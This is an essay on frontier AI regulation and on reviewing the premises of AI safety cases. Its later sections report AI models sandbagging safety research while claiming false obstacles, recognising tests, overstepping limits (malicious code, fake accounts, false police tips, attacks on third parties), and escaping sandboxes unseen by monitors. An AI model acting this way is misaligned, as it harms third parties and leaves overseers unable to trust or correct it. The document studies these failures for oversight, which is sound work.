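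Legislators in New York and California had earlier passed bills that barred developers from releasing unsafe AI models. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature approved in 2025 barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement without the ban. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. That bill contained a similar ban, and one committee's amendments would have added a Board of Frontier Models and outside audits from 2028 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer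 Protection's *SB 1047*).

Hochul's objection was reasonable, because a developer can't easily tell when a risk becomes unreasonable if nobody has defined the term. New York removed the duty, but a legislature can also fix a vague standard by having an agency define it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it replaced arguments about emergency cooling with a limit of 2,200 degrees.

### Illinois and the compliance audit

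Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in 2026, and it is the first to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year with technical expertise in frontier model safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

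The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended. That is an improvement because an auditor may find that an AI company never ran tests it had promised, just as an outside auditor could have discovered before the *Exxon Valdez* spill that the response barge was out of service.

The audit is much less likely to catch a wrong threshold. An auditor who finds that the developer ran the virology test, recorded a score of 79 against a threshold of 80, and followed its framework can report substantial compliance. The auditor may have the expertise to see that the threshold is too high, but the auditor's task under the law is to assess compliance. The consultants at Oroville Dam had a broader assignment and still missed the weak rock for decades.

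### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies offering a new general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in Europe to evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

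A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories write a framework, much as in California, but they also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Around the time of release, they send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they judged the risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This report is close to a safety case, and companies have to write down at least some of their premises to name those conditions.

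The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials can therefore tell a developer that its threshold is wrong, although the law doesn't require them to check any particular threshold.

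| Law | What the developer produces | Who in government receives it | Can officials reject it on technical grounds? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services (summaries and incidents) | No | Follow its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Follow its own framework |
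| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an annual outside audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No | Follow its own framework |
| EU AI Act and code | Evaluations, framework, safety report on each model | AI Office | Yes, mainly after release | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill would add a review of whether safeguards are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

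The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers by size. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would publish a framework that meets minimum federal requirements and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed assessor. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that only this top group would face a review of whether its safety practices are adequate.

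The assessor would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. Before licensing an assessor, the department would have to examine its proposed tests and methods and find them adequate, and it could revoke the licence if they became obsolete. Officials would review how the assessor checks models, but not necessarily the models themselves, much as the NRC has proposed to approve a reactor owner's programme for validating its calculations.

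Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The assessor would have to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 1 per cent. The NRC has the same difficulty with rare floods, but AI assessors have no historical record comparable to a century of tide measurements.

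Under the bill, a developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or not responding to its reports. The bill sets no specific fine for a developer that learns the safeguards are inadequate and continues anyway, though the department's rules might require some corrections.

The Secretary of Commerce could intervene if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order to suspend the model could last 45 days and would not require a technical assessment. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, but the Secretary would have to give written reasons for it and apply any test methods the department had published. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to prove its own case.

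The size threshold also rests on the premise that danger rises with the amount of computing used in training. The bill would let the department raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

The bill would override the states' laws on frameworks, audits and incident reports. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, argues for uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state ones. OpenAI had proposed in June that Congress write the state laws into federal law and then override the state versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

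### Anthropic's draft and a Senate bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that gives the government less discretion. Politico published it in October 2026. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the department's request. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

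In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that under the draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer the least demanding audit. The department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

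The criticism of self-certification is persuasive, because a weak evaluator would be cheaper and nobody could disqualify it. The case against the court is less clear. A judge is independent of the company and the administration, and can hear experts from each side. But judges have no technical staff, and the government would have to build a detailed case while an imminent danger continued. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's language on state laws. In November, Baker Botts still described the draft as early and private.

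Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. Officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The bill comes closest to the way regulators examine reactors, because government staff would test the product itself, but it sets no score that a model must reach before release.

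| Proposal | Who judges the safeguards | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Assessors licensed by the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce, who bears the burden of proof |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Department of Energy | Nobody on the basis of a score, but a company that refuses testing may not release |

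### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has already used an export law to force two advanced AI models offline. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

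The letter cited the risk of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers, but never this broadly.

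The best public evidence of what came before the order is July testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee that no other departments had done a review and that none was required. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards.

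This suggests that a technical assessment may have existed, but the testimony, as reported, did not make clear what the centre had tested or found. The central factual questions were how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards and whether the same methods worked on rival models. Testers could have answered much of this in days. The government had a good reason not to publish instructions for bypassing the safeguards, but it could have described the type of test and the result.

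On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards in the meantime. So officials obtained a change to the product that no state AI law would have let them demand.

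An executive order from the same month set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. That threat may make voluntary testing fairly effective. But no published standard exists, so a company can't tell in advance what result would satisfy the government.

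Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. The Act might not prevent a repeat of what happened in June, because an official could cite foreign espionage instead.

### Regulating management or approving models

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum make the best-developed case for regulating how companies manage AI risks. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed design rules. Chatbots, programs that read X-rays and software that steers cars are all AI, but they fail in different ways. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each company to find, monitor and reduce its own risks. They compare this duty to a leash, which lets a dog explore new ground while a person keeps hold of it, whereas a guardrail works only on a road that has already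 been laid out.

The argument against design standards is convincing for AI as a whole. No agency could write one standard covering hospitals, banks and cars, and a rule specifying how to train a chatbot in 2023 would have been useless by 2026. The argument is weaker for frontier models, which are few and much more alike. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By comparison, the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year.

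Arguments against fixed design rules do not count against requiring prior approval. A government could let AI developers use any method they liked but refuse permission if the developers could not show that it worked, as British inspectors do with reactors.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that developers of frontier models should carry the burden of proof, as companies do in aviation and medical devices, and that governments should be ready to license the most capable systems. The developer knows most about its model, so a regulator who has to prove danger starts at a disadvantage. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and governments cannot recall the copies. Even when a recall is possible, it comes too late for the first people harmed, as it did with DePuy's hip implants.

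Prior approval has serious drawbacks. The NRC's technical review of NuScale's design took about 41 months, by which time an AI model would be long out of date. A slow process would also favour large companies that can wait, and an agency without clear criteria could refuse a model for political reasons. The June suspension makes that last worry hard to dismiss, since Anthropic's customers lost access to two models and the government published no reasons for its order at the time. Supporters can answer that a written standard with deadlines and appeals would leave less room for such decisions than a private letter does. But it is unclear whether anyone yet knows enough to write a standard that separates safe models from dangerous ones.

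Supporters of management rules generally accept testing and outside reviewers, and supporters of prior approval also want companies to manage their risks well. They disagree mainly about what should happen when a competent assessor examines a model and can't tell whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would record the limits of its review and the company could normally release the model, whereas under prior approval the company couldn't release it until it produced better evidence.

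Which of these is better depends on the cost of delay. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year and a review delays it by two months, at a cost of about $1.7 billion. The review is worth that cost if it cuts the chance of the model causing a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than about 1 in 600. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million will think the review a waste, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent will think it well worth the delay. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is closer.

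## Reviewing the technical premises of AI safety claims

Without a record of past AI catastrophes, anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release has to rely mainly on its developer's arguments. Those arguments usually depend on four engineering premises:

- tests reveal what the model can do;
- the model behaves in real use much as it does in tests;
- training gives it the aims its developer intended;
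- monitoring catches it when it does something wrong.

Developers are fairly open about the weaknesses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, that models may recognise tests, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

### A safety case with its assumptions marked

Suppose a company wants to use a new model as an agent on its own computers, where it will write and run code for hours without supervision. A short safety case might go like this:

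1. Claim: the agent will almost never commit a serious violation of its permissions that nobody catches.
2. Evidence: in 1,000 test tasks that gave it a chance to exceed its permissions, it never did.
3. Calculation: by the 3/T rule, its rate in such tests is probably below 3 in 1,000.
4. Premise, assumed: the rate is no higher in real work.
5. Evidence: a monitoring program caught 90 of the 100 violations that staff planted to test it.
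6. Premise, assumed: it will catch the same share of the agent's own violations.
7. Conclusion: fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such chances will end in a violation that nobody catches.

An inspector could confirm steps 2 and 5 from the company's records, and the arithmetic is correct. But the case contains no evidence for step 4 or step 6, which have the same role as the 6-metre flood estimate at the coastal plant. If the real rate is 3 in 100 and the monitor catches only half the violations, the figure in step 7 rises to 150 in 10,000.

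Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues, who think AI researchers use the method badly. Most published examples are written once a model is finished, base the claim that it is safe on testers having found nothing wrong, and include little about choices made during training. In one example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, without an argument connecting the two. A reader would expect the missing argument to include something like step 4.

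### Whether tests reveal what a model can do

A model can score too high on a test by cheating or too low by not making a full effort. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that they had accidentally made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the program that detects cheating may miss some cases.

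In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling staff, who noticed the problem in August. The model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to a Chinese news account, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed essentially the same on both versions.

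The researchers also recalculated the gap after leaving out some of Astra's attempts. Each row of this table keeps the exclusions from the rows above it.

| Attempts left out | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Those where the written reasoning included a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Those where it included even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row links the weaker work to ethical doubts, but the doubts may not have caused it. They may have been most common on the tasks where Astra did worst for some other reason. OpenAI considers excessive caution the most likely explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the model was merely uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to misbehave.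 The researcher Neel Nanda answered that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

The motive matters less for the first premise, because anyone who used the safety versions to measure Astra's coding ability would have underestimated it by more than a third. An outsider could repeat the experiment on any model with a marking scheme the developer hasn't seen, and wouldn't need access to the training data or a theory of why the gap exists.

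*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed research sabotage by four earlier frontier models.

### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes UK AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended.

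If the same were true of the 1,000 clean tests in the invented safety case, only 40 would be free of that suspicion. By the 3/T rule, 40 clean tests show only that the violation rate is probably below about 1 in 13, rather than 1 in 333. This is the most pessimistic interpretation, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else.

Researchers have found differences in both directions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. But OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use. Tests can therefore help a company choose between two models, but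 a ranking doesn't provide the rate that step 4 needs.

A model's written output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Researchers can look at the model's internal activity instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports that in about 29 per cent of the main behavioural tests, the company's staff found internal signs of test awareness that the written reasoning did not mention. When they suppressed those signals, some measures of good behaviour got worse. An outsider with access to the model's internals could repeat this, though nobody can be sure that the method suppresses every form of awareness.

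A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

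### Whether training instils the intended aims

Developers shape a model's aims through training rather than writing them in code. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want, often using automated graders, and hope the model learns the intended aim and not something else that earns the same reward. OpenAI found that Astra's gap between safety and capabilities work grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one grader had scored quietly withholding help above both refusing openly and doing the whole job, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

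UK AISI also ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which Astra attacked third parties outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rate fell substantially when testers told Astra that anything not listed was off limits, so unclear instructions probably explain part of the result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards were switched off and that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Training had apparently made some of Astra's behaviour better and some worse.

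OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work accurately (ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The model had become less lazy about difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within its authorisation. That makes sense, because a model that learns to keep going when work gets hard may also keep going when it reaches a limit.

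Anthropic's report of 9 October describes much the same tendency on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* lists several cases from evaluations and internal use. One Claude model ran commands on a university's server, another submitted a real government form, and a third reached public data that a state agency normally charges for. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, apparently while making up sample content for an exercise. Anthropic calls most of this behavior persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, and considers the real-world impact minimal. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that, after the disclosure, Trump administration officials said AI companies must notify the parties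 affected by such incidents.

These cases are weak evidence that the models have harmful aims, but fairly good evidence that finishing a task can outweigh respecting a limit. The tests may also exaggerate the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that cybersecurity evaluations favour persistence, are run many thousands of times and use models with reduced safeguards.

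To examine this premise, an outside reviewer could run the same test on copies of a model saved at different points in training to find when an unwanted behavior appeared. The reviewer would then need to see what the graders were rewarding at that point, and companies have rarely shared such records.

### Whether monitoring catches what goes wrong

Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an AI agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and can block an action before it does harm.

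UK AISI told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures appear in a Chinese report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model's safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

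A monitor that also reads the reasoning should do better, but models are writing out less of their reasoning. Without writing out any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. In one set of tests, Astra also followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

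OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

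Monitoring has detected real incidents at very different speeds. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet on 20 September, an alert came after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Anthropic took from 18 July to 28 September to discover a false police tip.

An outsider can test a monitor by planting violations, as the invented company did in step 5. In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on such a test at Anthropic (METR 2026). METR found several new weaknesses in the monitoring, some since fixed, and judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The test is informative only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as real ones would be. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,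 suggests measuring how well a model could avoid detection and using the result to decide how much to trust a clean assessment.

### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

METR has published most of the detailed outside reviews, on terms that varied. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR saw an unredacted copy and a draft of an internal critique, and got written answers and interviews with key staff. In May 2026, METR rejected part of a later Anthropic report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

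Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, which it calls a rogue deployment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to begin a minimal rogue deployment at all four companies. The models were still too poor at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

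METR's staff had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. It did neither, but a reader of a favourable review can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. The company compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede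 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter for monitoring. If an architecture let a model reason more without writing anything down, monitors would be less useful, and reviewers might learn of it only from the results.

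Preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. SecurityWeek reported that while compiling material for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts the search had missed, scanned it, and found a fourth case.

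### What frontier AI auditing would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such arrangements into a profession. Private auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against outside standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access, relies less on the company's own statements and covers the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends that the leading companies adopt this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

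The proposal would go further than the compliance audit that Illinois will require from 2028 in two ways. First, auditors could choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, so they could ask whether a threshold of 80 should have been 60. Second, their findings would list the assumptions they depend on and would lapse when an important one stopped holding. Under such a rule, a flood estimate from 1970 would not have stayed in use for decades. In the invented safety case, the auditor would have to state step 4 as a condition, and the approval would expire if a new version of the model behaved differently in tests than in use.

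At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but an honest company could still have misjudged its model. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it. To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and an official body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

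### How far reactors and aircraft are a guide

A steel tube turns brittle at the same temperature whether or not an inspector is present, so a laboratory result applies to the plant if the conditions match. Matching the conditions is much harder when a model can recognise a test. Transformer reported that Apollo Research had doubts about the value of its own tests of Astra for this reason. Regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests. Engineers had written software to make the cars do this, and investigators could find the code, but nobody wrote equivalent code in Astra.

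Aviation regulators also depend on new airliners closely resembling old ones. AI models change much faster, and a new version can behave worse in ways its predecessor showed no sign of, as Astra did on safety research. OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next. A regulator who approved AI models by comparing them with earlier ones, as the FDA does for most medical devices, would have missed Astra's worse behavior.

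The reactor comparison is more useful for layers of protection. A model that monitors another model may share its blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. Reviewers could ask about shared blind spots just as they ask whether two generators are in the same basement.

Reviewers of AI also have some advantages. UK AISI could rerun the July incident many times with different instructions, whereas nobody can repeat the accident at Three Mile Island with one instrument changed. Companies also keep an enormous number of records of what their models did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of far more records than any collection of aircraft incident reports contains, though such a search finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for.

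### Reviewing a technology without a settled theory

Reactor engineers can calculate how fast water will escape from a broken pipe, but no one can calculate from a model's weights how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Some people conclude that technical review of AI should wait, since officials would have no accepted theory to check a model against and might impose arbitrary requirements, while others conclude that deployment should wait. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, said in response to the Astra study that such a surprise means "you have no idea what's going on in there".

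The history of reactor cooling counts against the first conclusion. In 1972 the theory of what happens when emergency water meets escaping steam was badly incomplete, but a public hearing still exposed weak evidence and led to stricter limits. Likewise, METR could see that a survey was too small without needing a theory of AI. The same history partly supports the second conclusion, because the AEC was already licensing plants on a premise that nobody had properly tested.

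One reply to both sides is that evidence about behaviour can substitute for theory. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease, after a clinical trial, without needing a theory of how it recognised a damaged retina. This works when failures are common enough to appear in a trial and the product behaves the same way afterwards. Both conditions probably hold for a coding agent's everyday mistakes. They are much more doubtful for the case that worries safety researchers most, a rare and deliberate violation by a model that suspects it is being tested.

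Another reply is that releasing a model in stages builds up the missing experience. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. Suppose 100 such organisations each give a model 3,000 tasks in a month, and none finds a serious violation. By the 3/T rule, the rate of serious violations in real work is then probably below 1 in 100,000. This is the evidence that step 4 lacked, provided that somebody would have noticed a violation and that the early users resemble the later ones.

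The experience may not last long enough to be useful. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during companies' own training and evaluations, before any customer was involved, so the first stage has to begin inside the company.

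I think the lack of a theory is a better argument for limiting what a model can access than for postponing review or all deployment. After discovering the incidents it reported in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting access is an inherently safer design, because a model without a connection can't send the police a false tip, whatever its aims are. Such a model is also less useful, and testing it reveals less about how it would behave with a connection.

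Someone still has to check that the connection is off. The OpenAI model that triggered the alert on 20 September was supposed to be working offline. In the cases Anthropic found among its transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.
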